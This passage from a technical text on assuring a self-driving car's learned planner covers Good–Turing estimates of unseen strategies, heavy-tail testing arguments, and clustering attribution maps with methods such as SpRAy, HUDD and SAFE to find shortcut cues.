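Here $s = \Phi_1/n$ and $d = \Phi_2/n$, where $\Phi_2$ is the number of kinds seen twice. Strictly, the formula uses expected values, not the counts from one sample. If six strategies each appeared in exactly two drives, the typical error is about 1.6 percentage points. As a rough guide, new strategies might turn up in 1% to 7% of future drives. Rajaraman and colleagues also quote an older guarantee that holds for every distribution, but it is useless here because it allows an error of more than 300% for 300 drives.

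Skorski (2021), in *Mean-Squared Accuracy of Good-Turing Estimator*, calculated the estimator's largest possible average squared error for any sample size and any number of kinds. For 300 observations, this maximum corresponds to a typical error of 4.5 percentage points. The figure would fall to about 2.1 points if the makers knew that the planner had at most 50 strategies, but it is hard to see how they would know that.

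The rule of three already allows for unseen kinds, provided that the drives are a fair sample and the makers would have recognized any improper cue. The Good–Turing estimate is useful because it doesn't require anyone to judge which strategies are improper. If people review a catalog of strategies instead of 540,000 maps, an estimated 4% of drives will contain a strategy they haven't reviewed. Many of these may be harmless, such as a sensible way of passing a street sweeper.

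### Blind-spot mass

A strategy seen once is hardly better understood than one never seen. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, therefore extend the idea to kinds that a sample contains too few times. For a threshold $\tau$, the blind-spot mass is the total probability of all states with fewer than $\tau$ observations:

$$B_n(\tau) = \sum_x P(x)\,\mathbf{1}\{N_n(x) < \tau\}$$

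Here $P(x)$ is the probability of state $x$ in operation and $N_n(x)$ is the number of times it appears in a sample of $n$. With $\tau = 1$, this is the unseen mass.

Pal and colleagues computed the blind-spot mass for 1,674 short windows of data from wrist-worn motion sensors and for 275 hospital admissions, which they grouped by the first four digits of the main diagnosis code. With a threshold of five, it was 0.949 for both datasets, which, taken at face value, means that about 95% of operation falls in states with fewer than five examples. They also used a public set of 1,533 motion windows from two people, covering 14 activities. They divided the activities more finely by sensor tilt and intensity of movement, first into 44 states and then into 78, and the blind-spot mass rose each time.

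The 95% figure would be a poor guide to what a carmaker should expect, because none of this is driving data and the figure depends heavily on how finely one divides the states. In the hospital data, it means that all but 14 of the 275 admissions had a diagnosis that occurred fewer than five times, which is not surprising when there are thousands of possible codes. The agreement between the two datasets isn't strong evidence of a general law, because Pal and colleagues divided the motion data especially finely for that comparison.

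Pal and colleagues present a Good–Turing framework, but for their results they replaced $P(x)$ with each state's observed share of the sample. This gives any state missing from the sample a probability of zero, so the calculated unseen mass is always zero. Good–Turing estimation gives all the kinds seen $k$ times a combined probability of $(k+1)\,\Phi_{k+1}/n$. For the city car, with 12 strategies seen once and six seen twice, the combined probability of strategies seen fewer than two times is 12/300 = 4% using observed shares and (12 + 2 × 6)/300 = 8% using Good–Turing estimation.

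Pal and colleagues also assume independent samples, but the windows in the public dataset are five seconds long and start every 2.5 seconds, so neighboring windows share half their data. A model doesn't necessarily perform badly in a state with few examples. Braat and colleagues found that they could tell little about a planner's errors from coverage of the training data.

The threshold itself applies to driving, because the makers can't learn much from one drive about what triggers a strategy. They could require at least five drives for each strategy and report how much driving involves strategies with fewer, estimated with the Good–Turing version using drives as the unit.

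### Three assumptions behind the numbers

All of these estimates assume that the makers sample driving that is representative of what the car will meet. Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, list "easy" miles and driving that leaves out the risky parts of the ODD among the threats to any road-testing campaign. Good–Turing estimation does not correct for this. If the test drivers never went out in rain, the 4% estimates only the chance of a new strategy on another dry drive.

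The planner must also stay the same. In a 2025 discussion of mileage calculations, Strigini said that the classical argument from accident-free operation assumes that neither the system nor the way it is used changes. Koopman added that every software update, perhaps weekly, could invalidate earlier experience. If the city car's makers updated the planner after every 30 drives, they tested ten planners. For a cue that is fixed for a whole drive, the bound for the current version then rises from 1% to about 10%, because only 30 drives tested it. An assessor could argue that most updates leave most strategies intact, but would need evidence for that.

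The third assumption is that people sort explanations into kinds consistently. If an analyst splits "follows the car ahead" into separate strategies for vans, taxis and buses, the number of strategies seen only once may rise from 12 to 30. The estimate then rises from 4% to 10%, although the planner and the drives have not changed. Merging strategies can also lower the estimate.

People revise their categories as they look at data. Adee, Gansch and colleagues at Bosch (2023), in *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving*, started with experts' lists of conditions that degrade lidar perception, such as occlusion and reflection. A statistical test then picked out scenes that a model built from these lists explained poorly, and the experts examined those scenes for conditions to add. This is a good way to discover problems, but counts made before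 and after such a revision aren't comparable. The makers should fix the grouping rule before they count, then repeat the calculation with a coarser and a finer rule to see how much the estimate changes.

### The heavy-tail argument

Even with a fair sample and a fixed planner, there may be too many rare situations for testing to cover. *Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018) illustrates this with two imaginary worlds. In both, a vehicle meets an unsafe surprise once per million miles on average, and its developers test it for a billion miles.

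| | Few kinds of surprise | Many kinds of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds | 100 | 100,000 |
| Miles between surprises of one kind | 100 million | 100 billion |
| Surprises met during the test | About 1,000 | About 1,000 |
| Kinds met at least once | Practically all | About 1% |
| Miles per surprise after fixing every kind met | Far more, with luck | 1.01 million |

In the second world, the developers fix about a thousand problems and the vehicle is hardly any safer. A distribution like this has a heavy tail, so events too rare to expect individually make up a large share of the total. According to *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), a heavy tail could mean that a simple cycle of driving, failing and fixing is not enough to make the vehicle acceptably safe.

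Developers can judge which of the two worlds they are in by counting the kinds of surprise that appear only once in their records; the total number of surprises doesn't distinguish the two. In the first world, each kind appears about ten times, and almost none appears only once. In the second, about 990 of the 1,000 surprises are the only one of their kind, so Good–Turing estimation gives a 99% chance that the next surprise will be of a new kind.

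In 2018, Koopman wrote "heavy tail distribution" with a question mark, but he now expects such a distribution for vehicles in open traffic. He adds in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* that an unfamiliar situation can consist entirely of familiar parts. For example, a person with a hand on a fixed stop sign is probably waiting to cross, while a person holding a stop sign on a loose pole is directing traffic. A training set can contain any number of people, poles and stop signs and still lack the second scene.

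One reply is that rare cases aren't necessarily difficult. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) accepts that the distribution is long-tailed, perhaps heavy-tailed, but notes that a network can handle many cases that didn't come up in development. The street sweeper may be new to the planner but resemble a slow truck closely enough for the planner to handle it. The safety standard ISO 21448 still requires developers to determine how much rare cases contribute to the remaining risk.

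Simulation can reach rare events sooner. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) assigns each simulated drive a continuous safety score and estimates the probability that the score falls below a dangerous level. This can reduce the number of trials needed to estimate a very small probability. But the estimate applies to the traffic distribution programmed into the simulator, where any kind of event that nobody included has zero probability.

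Koopman and Wagner accept that the uncertainty will remain when a vehicle goes on sale. In their example, a developer has recorded 100 million miles of data, and any particular event that happens once per 100 million miles has a 37% chance of being absent from them. There may be many such events. They would allow deployment if the evidence supports a reasonable expectation of safety and the developer has a strong safety culture, monitors near misses, and corrects their causes without waiting for crashes. This makes the first public users part of the test, which is a serious drawback if the expectation is wrong.

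More recently, Koopman has argued that developers only have to catch enough edge cases to make the remaining risk tolerable, and that robotaxi companies already rely on remote human assistants for the rest. Remote assistance works only if the vehicle detects that it needs help, and he warns that learned models tend to be overconfident in edge cases. A planner that relies on a shortcut may not request help, because the scene looks ordinary from its inputs.

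A planner may have fewer rare strategies than there are rare situations, because one strategy can apply in many scenes. For example, a planner that treats any bright patch high in the image as a red signal could fail in thousands of scenes with billboards, reflections or a low sun, all because of that one strategy. If many rare failures share a cause in this way, 300 drives could reveal a large part of the planner's strategies even though they contain a tiny part of what can happen on the road. The makers can't assume this in advance, but once they can group their explanations consistently, the number of strategies seen only once would give some indication of whether it is true.

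## Clustering attribution maps to find a model's strategies

The city car's makers have 12,000 braking maneuvers and want a catalog of the strategies the planner used. At ten seconds per map, one person could look at an attribution map for each maneuver in about 33 hours, but they might miss some of the strategies. Lapuschkin and colleagues missed the aeroplane padding when they inspected maps by hand, and someone who has looked at maps for a week will probably not remember that 30 of them had the same bright corner. Researchers therefore use algorithms to summarize the maps before anyone looks at them.

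### Averages and representative examples

The simplest summary is an average map, which works well for a cue that is always in the same place. The older, non-neural classifier that Lapuschkin and colleagues studied used source tags to recognize horses. Its average horse map is bright along the bottom and in the lower left corner, where the tags are. A cue whose position varies between images, such as a billboard, would appear only as a faint blur.

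A weak influence in every frame can also produce the same average as a strong influence in a few. If the average braking map has 5% of its relevance in the lower left corner of the windshield, the planner may give that corner a little weight every time it brakes, or it may rely on the corner completely in one braking maneuver out of 20, which would be much more dangerous.

Other simple statistics have similar problems. For each class, Lapuschkin and colleagues divided the average positive relevance per pixel outside the object by the average inside it. Their neural network had learned to use the padding in aeroplane images as well as the aeroplane, but its ratio for that class was low, which suggests that it mostly used the aeroplane. The city car's makers could miss a similar strategy if they flagged only maps with more than 20% of the relevance outside the road scene.

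Another approach is to choose a few representative explanations and show them to a person. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) proposed a way of doing this in *Why Should I Trust You?*, the paper that introduced LIME. LIME explains a decision by fitting a simple linear model to the original model's answers on altered versions of the input. The selection method, called submodular pick, looks for a small set of explanations that together cover the important features. If $W_{ij}$ is the weight of feature $j$ in explanation $i$, the importance of the feature is $I_j = \sqrt{\sum_i |W_{ij}|}$, and the method looks for the set $V$ of a fixed size that maximizes

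$$c(V) = \sum_j \mathbf{1}\{\text{some explanation in } V \text{ uses feature } j\}\; I_j$$

It adds one explanation at a time, always the one that increases the total most.

This rule gives rare cues low importance. If the car ahead has a weight of 1 in each of 9,000 maneuvers and a reflection has a weight of 1 in each of 30, their importances are 95 and 5.5. A person who sees only ten explanations will see the reflection only if more common features don't fill all ten places. The rule also counts each feature separately. Once the set includes a map in which the planner used both a stopped car and a red signal, a map in which it used only the car adds nothing to the total, even though the second map is the one that would show the planner using the car as a stand-in for the signal.

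### Spectral relevance analysis

Lapuschkin and colleagues developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) to sort all the maps into groups, so that a person can look at a few examples from each. It has seven steps:

1. Compute an attribution map for every input of interest, usually all inputs that lead to the same decision.
2. Shrink the maps to the same small size. Lapuschkin's team added up the relevance in each cell of a 20 × 20 grid, which leaves 400 numbers per map.
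3. Link each map to the $k$ maps most similar to it.
4. Write the links as a matrix called the graph Laplacian.
5. Compute the lowest eigenvalues of this matrix and their eigenvectors, and look for a large gap between successive eigenvalues.
6. Use the eigenvectors to sort the maps into clusters.
7. Have a person look at each cluster and decide what its maps have in common.

A small example with six braking frames shows why this works. Each map is shrunk to two cells, one containing the car ahead and the other a reflection in the windshield.

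| Frame | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection's share of the relevance | 5% | 10% | 25% | 50% | 68% | 88% |

Let $w_{ij} = 1$ if frame $i$ is among the $k$ nearest neighbors of frame $j$, or the other way round, and $w_{ij} = 0$ otherwise. With $k = 2$, frames 1, 2 and 3 all have links to one another, and so do frames 4, 5 and 6. There is one more link, between frames 3 and 4, because frame 3 is closer to frame 4 than frame 6 is. If $d_i$ is the number of links that frame $i$ has, the graph Laplacian is

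$$L = \operatorname{diag}(d_1, \dots, d_6) - W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 & -1 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ -1 & 2 & -1 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ -1 & -1 & 3 & -1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & -1 & 3 & -1 & -1 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & -1 & 2 & -1 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & -1 & -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

An eigenvector of $L$ assigns a number $x_i$ to each frame, and its eigenvalue is

$$\lambda = \frac{\sum_{i<j} w_{ij}\,(x_i - x_j)^2}{\sum_i x_i^2}$$

The eigenvalue is therefore small when linked frames get similar numbers. The lowest eigenvalue is always 0, because giving every frame the same number makes all the differences 0. If the frames fall into two groups with no links between them, each group can have its own number, so the second eigenvalue is also 0. If there are only a few links between the groups, the second eigenvalue is slightly above 0.

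The six eigenvalues in the example are 0, 0.44, 3, 3, 3 and 4.56. The jump from 0.44 to 3, called the eigengap, indicates two groups. The eigenvector for 0.44 is proportional to (1, 1, 0.56, −0.56, −1, −1), so its signs separate frames 1 to 3 from frames 4 to 6. When there are more groups, a clustering algorithm such as k-means groups the maps by their values in several eigenvectors. A person looking at the two clusters here would see the car ahead in one and the reflection in the other, although frame 4 is split evenly between the two.

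The number of neighbors can change the result even when the maps stay the same:

| Neighbors per frame | Eigenvalues | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1, 3, 3 | Two groups with no link between them |
| 2 | 0, 0.44, 3, 3, 3, 4.56 | Two groups with one link between them |
| 3 | 0, 2, 4, 4, 6, 6 | No clear gap |

Each map is linked to its $k$ nearest neighbors, so a group can separate completely from the rest only if it has at least $k + 1$ maps. Lapuschkin and colleagues set $k$ to the logarithm of the number of maps, which would be about 9 for the 12,000 braking maneuvers. If the planner used a strategy in only five of them, those five maps would be linked to maps of other strategies, however distinctive the five were. Lapuschkin and colleagues also used a normalized form of the Laplacian, which lets them compare classes with different numbers of images.

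### Horses, aeroplanes and pinball

Lapuschkin and colleagues found four clusters in the older classifier's relevance maps for horse pictures. In one, the relevance was on the horse and rider, and in another it was on wooden hurdles and other surroundings of a riding competition. In the other two it was on the source tag, with portrait pictures in one cluster and landscape pictures in the other. SpRAy grouped the maps automatically, but people looked at the clusters, named them and decided that a tag is an improper reason to see a horse. The team's statement that SpRAy provides this summary without any human interaction is therefore true only of the grouping.

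Test scores would not have revealed the tag. The older classifier's average precision for horses was 80.45%, nearly the same as the neural network's 81.60%. Clustering the photographs instead of the maps didn't separate the tagged pictures either, because the tag covers very few pixels. When Lapuschkin and colleagues related each model's success to visible features of the pictures, both models seemed to depend on hurdles, but the neural network's maps showed that it was using the horses, shown from the front in mid-jump.

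The neural network's aeroplane maps had unusually large gaps between their lowest eigenvalues. One small cluster contained maps with strong relevance along the top and bottom borders, which is how the team discovered the padding cue. Changing the padding changed the network's output considerably, so the cluster corresponded to something the network used. Clustering the photographs themselves had only separated aeroplanes in a clear blue sky from aeroplanes on the ground.

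One strategy can also produce several clusters. In a recording of a network playing a pinball video game, Lapuschkin and colleagues found three main clusters of maps. Two came from the same trick, in which the network nudged the table to move the ball up and down through a scoring switch. The ball was high in one cluster and low in the other. SpRAy groups maps by where the relevance is, so it splits a strategy into separate clusters when the cue moves.

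Clustering can also merge different strategies that use the same part of the image. For example, the city car's planner might use the distance to the car ahead, its brake lights, or the car as a stand-in for a red signal. The maps for all three strategies would probably end up in one cluster, because the relevance is on the rear of the car in each.

### Extending the method to ImageNet

PASCAL VOC has 20 classes, so a team can study the eigenvalues of each one. ImageNet, a much larger collection, has 1,000 classes and more than a million images. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, therefore automated the decision about which classes to look at first. They cluster the maps of a class in several ways and calculate a separability score $R$ for each clustering $C$, which is high if the clusters are compact and far apart. The score for the class is the average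 over the set $\mathcal{K}$ of clusterings:

$$\tau = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{K}|} \sum_{C \in \mathcal{K}} R(C)$$

To check the score, they inspected the 20 classes with the highest $\tau$, the 20 with the lowest and 63 chosen at random, and judged whether each class contained a suspicious cue. The ranking agreed well with their judgments among the top 20, but it was hardly better than chance among the random classes and the bottom 20. They found a few suspicious cues even in the bottom 20. The score is therefore useful for choosing which classes to inspect first, but unreliable for ruling classes out. They had developed the score themselves, and they acknowledge that their labels were subjective.

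The clusters they inspected included a watermark on pictures of garbage trucks, mannequin heads in pictures of stoles, and two different watermarks on pictures of cartons. Laptops had a strikingly high score because of a large cluster of nearly identical pictures of one laptop with different patterns on its lid. Neighboring frames from one drive could easily produce a high score in the same way.

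An improper strategy doesn't always appear in the most distinct cluster. For the class "swimming trunks", Anders and colleagues divided the maps into 32 clusters and ranked them by their contribution to the score. The top two contained valid pictures of swimming trunks. The third contained male upper bodies, which often appear with swimming trunks but shouldn't be used to identify them. An engineer who checked only the top two clusters would have approved the class.

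A suspicious cluster may also matter less than it seems. When Anders and colleagues added the garbage-truck watermark to every validation picture, the network's accuracy hardly changed. A cluster is only evidence of a possible shortcut until someone tests whether the cue affects the network's decision.

Free software now covers the whole procedure. *Software for Dataset-wide XAI* (Anders, Neumann and colleagues, 2021) describes three packages: Zennit computes the maps, CoRelAy clusters them, and ViRelAy is a web application for exploring the results. The sample program uses eight eigenvalues and tries every number of clusters from 2 to 19. CoRelAy saves intermediate results, so trying another setting takes little extra work. This also makes it easy to keep changing settings until the clusters look the way someone expected.

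### The 2026 reproducibility study

The horse tags are encouraging, but nobody knew in advance how many strategies the horse classifier had, so they don't show how many SpRAy missed. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender tested SpRAy on image sets where they knew the number, and got mixed results. Unfamiliarity with the method is unlikely to explain those results, because Delzer and Bender belong to the same machine learning group at the Technical University of Berlin as some of SpRAy's developers.

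Most of their image sets had 1,000 pictures in two equal classes, with a misleading cue that nearly always went with one class. In the symmetric version, each class had 490 pictures in which the cue matched the class and ten in which it didn't. In the asymmetric version, one class was split evenly between the cue's two values and the other was split 490 to 10. They trained a network on each set, then used SpRAy to work out which value each picture had.

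Some of the networks relied almost entirely on the cue, so SpRAy had a very strong shortcut to find. One network had to judge whether a small square was dark or bright, with background brightness as the misleading cue. In the symmetric version, the network was right on 97.5% of the validation pictures, where the cue still worked, but on only 51.1% of a balanced test set.

The table shows how well Delzer and Bender recovered the groups of ten. Each symmetric set has two such groups, one per class, and each asymmetric set has one.

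| Task and misleading cue | Version | Pictures assigned to each group of ten | How many of those belonged there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square; background brightness | Symmetric | 10 and 11 | 10 and 9 |
| | Asymmetric | 9 | 9 |
| Smiling or not; boldness of a watermark | Symmetric | 30 and 12 | 6 and 7 |
| | Asymmetric | No usable labels | |
| Blond or not; gender | Both | No usable labels | |
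| Cancer in tissue samples; color cast from the hospital | Symmetric | 11 in one class, no usable labels in the other | 8 |
| | Asymmetric | 11 | 9 |

The results are excellent for the squares but much worse for the watermarks, even though the method's original success was with a watermark. One cluster contained six of the ten non-smiling faces with a bold watermark, plus 24 faces that didn't belong. An engineer who assumed that every face in that cluster had a bold watermark would conclude that 6% of the non-smiling faces had one, when the true share was 2%.

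Labels were also unreliable in larger groups. In the asymmetric tissue set, 250 healthy samples came from each of two hospitals. Only 71% and 65% of the labels in these two groups were correct, compared with about 50% for guessing. A fifth set, of ovarian follicles, had a naturally occurring misleading cue, follicle size, and every group had more than ten samples. The share of correct labels in this set ranged from 63% to 97%.

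Even these figures probably overstate how well the method works. Automatic clustering almost never produced usable labels, so Delzer and Bender drew most of the clusters by hand on two-dimensional plots, after trying many settings. They knew which cue they were looking for, and they doubt that someone who didn't could reproduce the results.

They suggest several reasons for the difficulty. Gender is a complex cue that combines hair, chin, eyebrows and makeup, so the maps for one gender share no single pattern. The network also relied on gender less than the other networks relied on watermarks or backgrounds, so there may have been less to find. Every face in the smiling set had a watermark that varied only in boldness, whereas the horse tag was either present or absent.

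Very small groups make all of this harder. With the logarithm rule, each map in a class of 500 has six neighbors. A group of ten can separate completely only if every map in it is more similar to six others in the group than to any of the 490 maps outside it. This can easily happen with ten maps of plain squares but is unlikely with ten maps of varied faces.

SpRAy also grouped images by features that nobody had planned as cues. Some tissue samples had a black bar across part of the image, and these formed a more conspicuous group than the color cast did. Faces in the hair-color set often grouped by background color. Delzer and Bender count these features as distractions because they were trying to recover a particular cue, but an engineer looking for unknown shortcuts might find them useful. Delzer and Bender had no correct labels for the black bar or the background color, so they could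 not measure how accurate those clusters were.

### Choices that change the clusters

Attribution methods can score a network's internal units as well as the input pixels, and analysts can cluster those scores instead. In the study by Delzer and Bender, the choice of layer had the largest effect on label quality. For background brightness, layer 6 of the network separated the groups better than layer 12, near the output. The more complex cues usually needed one of the last two layers before the output. Anders and colleagues similarly found that watermarks and borders separated best at the input, and the male upper bodies at a deeper layer.

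Internal scores are attractive for driving because heatmaps display light and weather poorly, but the units that respond to them may still form a pattern that an algorithm can group. A person can't see what such a pattern means, though, and has to infer it from the pictures in the cluster.

The clusters also depend on how the distance between maps is measured. Comparing maps cell by cell makes sense if a given cell contains the same sort of thing in every picture. *Identifying Alzheimer's Disease Prediction Strategies of Convolutional Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) meets this condition for brain scans by warping every map to a standard brain before clustering. Street scenes have no standard layout, so a driving model needs a different solution.

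Choosing the number of clusters is partly a judgment call. A clear eigengap settles it, but real maps often don't have one, and the plots people use instead can show different groupings. Delzer and Bender compared two common plotting methods, t-SNE and UMAP, and found that UMAP separated the groups more sharply but tended to break the largest one into fragments, which could be mistaken for extra strategies. The number of eigenvectors also matters, because a few may be enough to isolate one dominant cue but not a cue made up of several features.

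Good clusters seem to depend on maps that are consistent within a group and differ from those in other groups. Better-looking heatmaps don't reliably improve the clusters. Delzer and Bender got good clusters from rough maps of squares but poor ones from clear maps of faces.

Without correct labels, the makers of the city car can't know which settings are best, but they can try several and see which clusters keep appearing. Lapuschkin and colleagues varied the grid size and got the same main results with 5 × 5, 10 × 10 and 50 × 50 cells. A cluster that appears only at one layer and with one number of neighbors deserves less trust, although it may still be worth testing.

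### Claims that a list of clusters can support

If the makers run SpRAy on their 12,000 braking maps and get nine clusters, they should write in the safety case that people distinguished nine recurring patterns of relevance in those 12,000 maneuvers with those settings. It would be wrong to write that the planner has nine braking strategies. The makers should also list the settings and include sample frames from each cluster, so that an assessor can check whether the names fit.

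The list of strategies covers only what was recorded, so it can't include a strategy that the planner uses only in conditions the test cars never met. It also depends on the resolution of the analysis. If a distant signal and a billboard fall into the same cell of a 20 × 20 grid, their relevance becomes a single number and clustering can't separate them. The cluster names are interpretations. An analyst might label a cluster "keeps its distance from the car ahead" when the planner is using stopped cars as a stand-in for red signals, and only a test that removes the car or changes the signal could show which strategy it uses.

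If a cluster points to an improper cue and a test confirms it, the planner sometimes relies on that cue. Finding no such cluster is only weak evidence that the planner avoids improper cues, since suspicious cues turned up even in ImageNet classes with low scores. Cluster sizes are also unreliable estimates of how often a model uses a strategy, as the cluster of 30 faces showed.

The clusters are also a poor basis for the Good–Turing estimate of unseen strategies, which depends on the number of strategies that appeared in only one drive. If the planner used a strategy in only three maneuvers, all in one drive, each of the three resulting maps would have at least seven links to maps of other strategies when $k$ is 9, and the strategy would probably disappear into a larger cluster. The count of strategies seen in only one drive would then be too low, and so would the estimated chance of meeting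 a new strategy. The makers could partly correct for this by listing the maps that are unusually far from even their nearest neighbors and having someone inspect each one.

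## Adapting clustering to driving models

SpRAy was designed for photographs that each have one label, but the city car's frames come from moving cameras and its planner outputs a path. Its makers therefore have to adapt the method before they can learn much from clusters of their 12,000 braking maps.

### Cues that move

SpRAy compares maps cell by cell. Suppose one map has all its relevance on a brake light in one cell, a second has it on the same brake light one cell to the left, and a third on a billboard in the far corner. The Euclidean distance between any two of these maps is √2, so the distances give no basis for grouping the two brake lights together. Real cues cover several cells, which reduces the effect, but a car 8 meters ahead and a car 40 meters ahead still share few cells.

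A coarser grid reduces the effect of small shifts, but it merges cues that are close together. The makers could instead use a perception system to outline the objects in each frame and add up the relevance inside each outline. A map might then become "lead car 60%, signal 5%, road surface 20%, everything else 15%", wherever those objects are in the picture. This works only for cues the perception system can recognize, so a reflection in the windshield would end up in "everything else".

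The makers can also cluster explanations using the network's internal units. A convolutional layer has many channels, each of which responds to one pattern at every position in the image. Adding up a channel's relevance over all positions gives a number that barely changes when the pattern moves. This sum discards the pattern's position, which sometimes matters, for example when one red signal applies to the car's own lane and another to the lane beside it.

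### Choosing the output to explain

Relevance propagation divides one number among the inputs, so the analyst has to choose which number to use. The steering angle is a poor choice. On a straight road it is close to zero, so the positive and negative relevance nearly cancel even if the network is following the lane markings closely. Left and right bends also give relevance of opposite sign, which could split a single strategy into two clusters.

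For braking, the makers could explain a difference, such as the score of the selected path minus that of the best path that maintains the car's speed. The map would then show what favored braking over maintaining speed.

Some planners, such as GTRS, rate each path on several criteria, and an analyst can explain one rating at a time. Motzkus and Bernhard warn that high ratings are hard to explain because attribution methods work best on patterns that are present. The traffic-light rating in GTRS, for example, is highest when there is no violation, which includes every scene without a traffic light. Motzkus and Bernhard recommend looking at the lowest-rated cases and suggest that future planners score violations instead. When they examined forward paths that would probably hit the car in front, the units that respond to a car ahead influenced the collision ratings much more strongly than they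 did for the selected paths.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Attribution Predict Risk?*, explain the whole path at once. They divide the camera images into small regions and measure how far the planned path $\hat{y}$ moves when the planner sees only a set of regions $S$, and when it sees everything except $S$:

$$F(S) = \lambda_{\text{nec}}\,\lVert \hat{y}_{\text{without } S} - \hat{y} \rVert \;-\; \lambda_{\text{suf}}\,\lVert \hat{y}_{\text{only } S} - \hat{y} \rVert$$

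A set scores highly if removing it changes the path a lot and keeping only that set changes the path very little. The weights λ balance the two terms. The score works for any planner that outputs a path, but it ignores the direction of the change. A region that shifts the path two meters to the left can score the same as one that makes the car stop two meters later, although only the second affects braking.

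### Several cameras and past inputs

Yang and colleagues studied planners that use six cameras. They rank the regions from all six views in one list, because a separate map for each camera would not show which view mattered most. Every test requires another run of the planner, so to save time they first rank groups of neighboring regions, then the regions inside each group.

Researchers summarized each frame's attribution in three statistics: how evenly it is spread over all the pixels, how widely it is spread within each view, and how unequally it is divided among the cameras. They tested three planners on the 150 validation scenes of nuScenes, a public driving dataset. Given one frame in which the planned path would hit something and one in which it wouldn't, a model using the three statistics ranked the first as riskier about 77% of the time. A model using the number and arrangement of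 visible objects did so 55% to 64% of the time. The model using the three statistics also averaged 77% on scenes that the researchers had not used to fit it.

The shape of a relevance map therefore contains some information about risk. But the statistics do not record which objects the relevance falls on, so a map concentrated on a pedestrian can get the same values as one concentrated on a billboard. Yang and colleagues computed the statistics frame by frame and did not look for recurring strategies.

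Evidence can also come from different moments. GTRS receives an image that shows two moments side by side, and Motzkus and Bernhard found one unit that highlights the car ahead in the left half and another that highlights it in the right half. An analyst who didn't know about this layout could mistake the one car for two.

Driving models can also use inputs other than images. In the planner that Gagvani and colleagues built, the route instruction alone explained 26.1% of the variation in the internal features, and past motion explained another 24.0%. A pixel map leaves both out. The city car's makers should add the relevance of these inputs to each map before clustering, and give them enough weight that the thousands of pixels do not dominate the clustering.

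A camera can also contribute nothing. Motzkus and Bernhard found that removing the rear camera's input from iPad, the other planner they studied, did not change its internal features. Clustering would not draw attention to this, because every map would be equally blank in that view. The makers should therefore check each camera's total relevance separately.

### Clusters made of one drive

If the makers clustered all 540,000 frames with the logarithm rule, each map would be linked to its 13 nearest neighbors. For a frame from a long wait at a red light, all 13 would probably come from the same wait. Long stops would form their own clusters, and the eigengap would reflect the number of stops more than the number of strategies.

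Keeping one map per braking maneuver removes most of these duplicates. But maneuvers from one drive still share the same weather, streets and camera mount, so the makers should check which drives and cars each cluster comes from. The results might look like this:

| Cluster | Maps | Drives | Cars | Possible explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 240 | 10 | A strategy that the planner uses widely |
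| B | 35 | 1 | 1 | Similar scenery throughout one drive, or a cue such as a smear on the windshield |
| C | 60 | 24 | 1 | Something about that car, such as its camera mount |

Cluster B may be an artifact of the recording or a dangerous shortcut, and the maps alone aren't enough to tell which. The makers could prevent such clusters by linking maps only to maps from other drives, but that would also hide any strategy that appears in just one drive, which the Good–Turing estimate depends on counting. It makes sense to run the clustering with and without this restriction and compare the results.

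Motzkus and Bernhard had a similar problem with their sparse autoencoders. Their benchmark contains several moments from each recording and some places filmed on different dates, so a feature can come to stand for one recording instead of anything general about driving. They therefore scored each autoencoder as

$$S = 0.5\,F + 0.5\,R^2 - 0.2\,\max(0,\; a - a_{\text{random}})$$

Here $F$ measures how well the features predict the driving command, $R^2$ how well they predict speed and acceleration, and $a$ how accurately a classifier can identify the recording from them. The last term penalizes any accuracy above chance. One type of autoencoder, which builds each feature from typical data points, scored 0.44, while a standard one of the same size scored 0.90. Motzkus and Bernhard suspect that the first type memorized recordings.

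The penalty is mild, since even features that identified every recording perfectly would lose less than 0.2. For the city car, the accuracy $a$ would be useful by itself, because if a classifier can usually tell which drive a map came from, the clusters probably reflect both the drives and the planner's strategies.

### HUDD and SAFE

The closest work on automotive networks groups images that a network gets wrong. Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues (2020), in *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning*, call their method HUDD. It works as follows:

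1. Run the network on labeled test images and keep the ones it gets wrong.
2. Use relevance propagation to score every unit in every internal layer for each of these images.
3. Rescale the scores and, for each layer, compute the Euclidean distance between every pair of images.
4. Start with each image as its own cluster and keep merging the two clusters whose merger adds least to the variation within clusters. Choose the number of clusters at the point where having more would barely make them tighter.
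5. Keep the layer with the tightest clusters, allowing for their size.
6. Have an engineer look at a few images from each cluster and work out what they have in common.
7. Select new images that are close to the clusters, label them, and retrain the network with them.

Fahmy and colleagues tested HUDD on six networks, but only one, which recognizes traffic signs, processes images of the road. Four others use simulated images of people in a car to determine gaze direction, whether the eyes are open, head position and the location of facial landmarks. The sixth detects eyeglasses in photographs.

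The landmark network has 27 outputs, so the researchers had to choose which one to explain. They chose the output with the largest error and clustered the images separately for each part of the face. The city car's makers couldn't choose an output this way for ordinary driving, because measuring the error requires knowing the correct output.

HUDD also only partly solves the problem of moving cues. In five of the six networks, a typical convolutional layer has 256 channels at 169 positions, and HUDD compares all 43,264 scores one by one, so the same pattern in a different place still counts as a difference. This matters less for cropped pictures of eyes and faces than it would for street scenes.

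Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues (2022), in *Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs*, replaced the heatmaps with a description of what the images look like. Their method, SAFE, passes each failing image through a standard network trained on ImageNet, reduces the features to 256 numbers, and clusters them with DBSCAN, which treats dense regions as clusters and leaves out isolated images as noise. SAFE doesn't need access to the failing network's internals and is much faster. For the gaze network's new images, extracting the features took about three minutes, compared with 65 minutes for computing the heatmaps.

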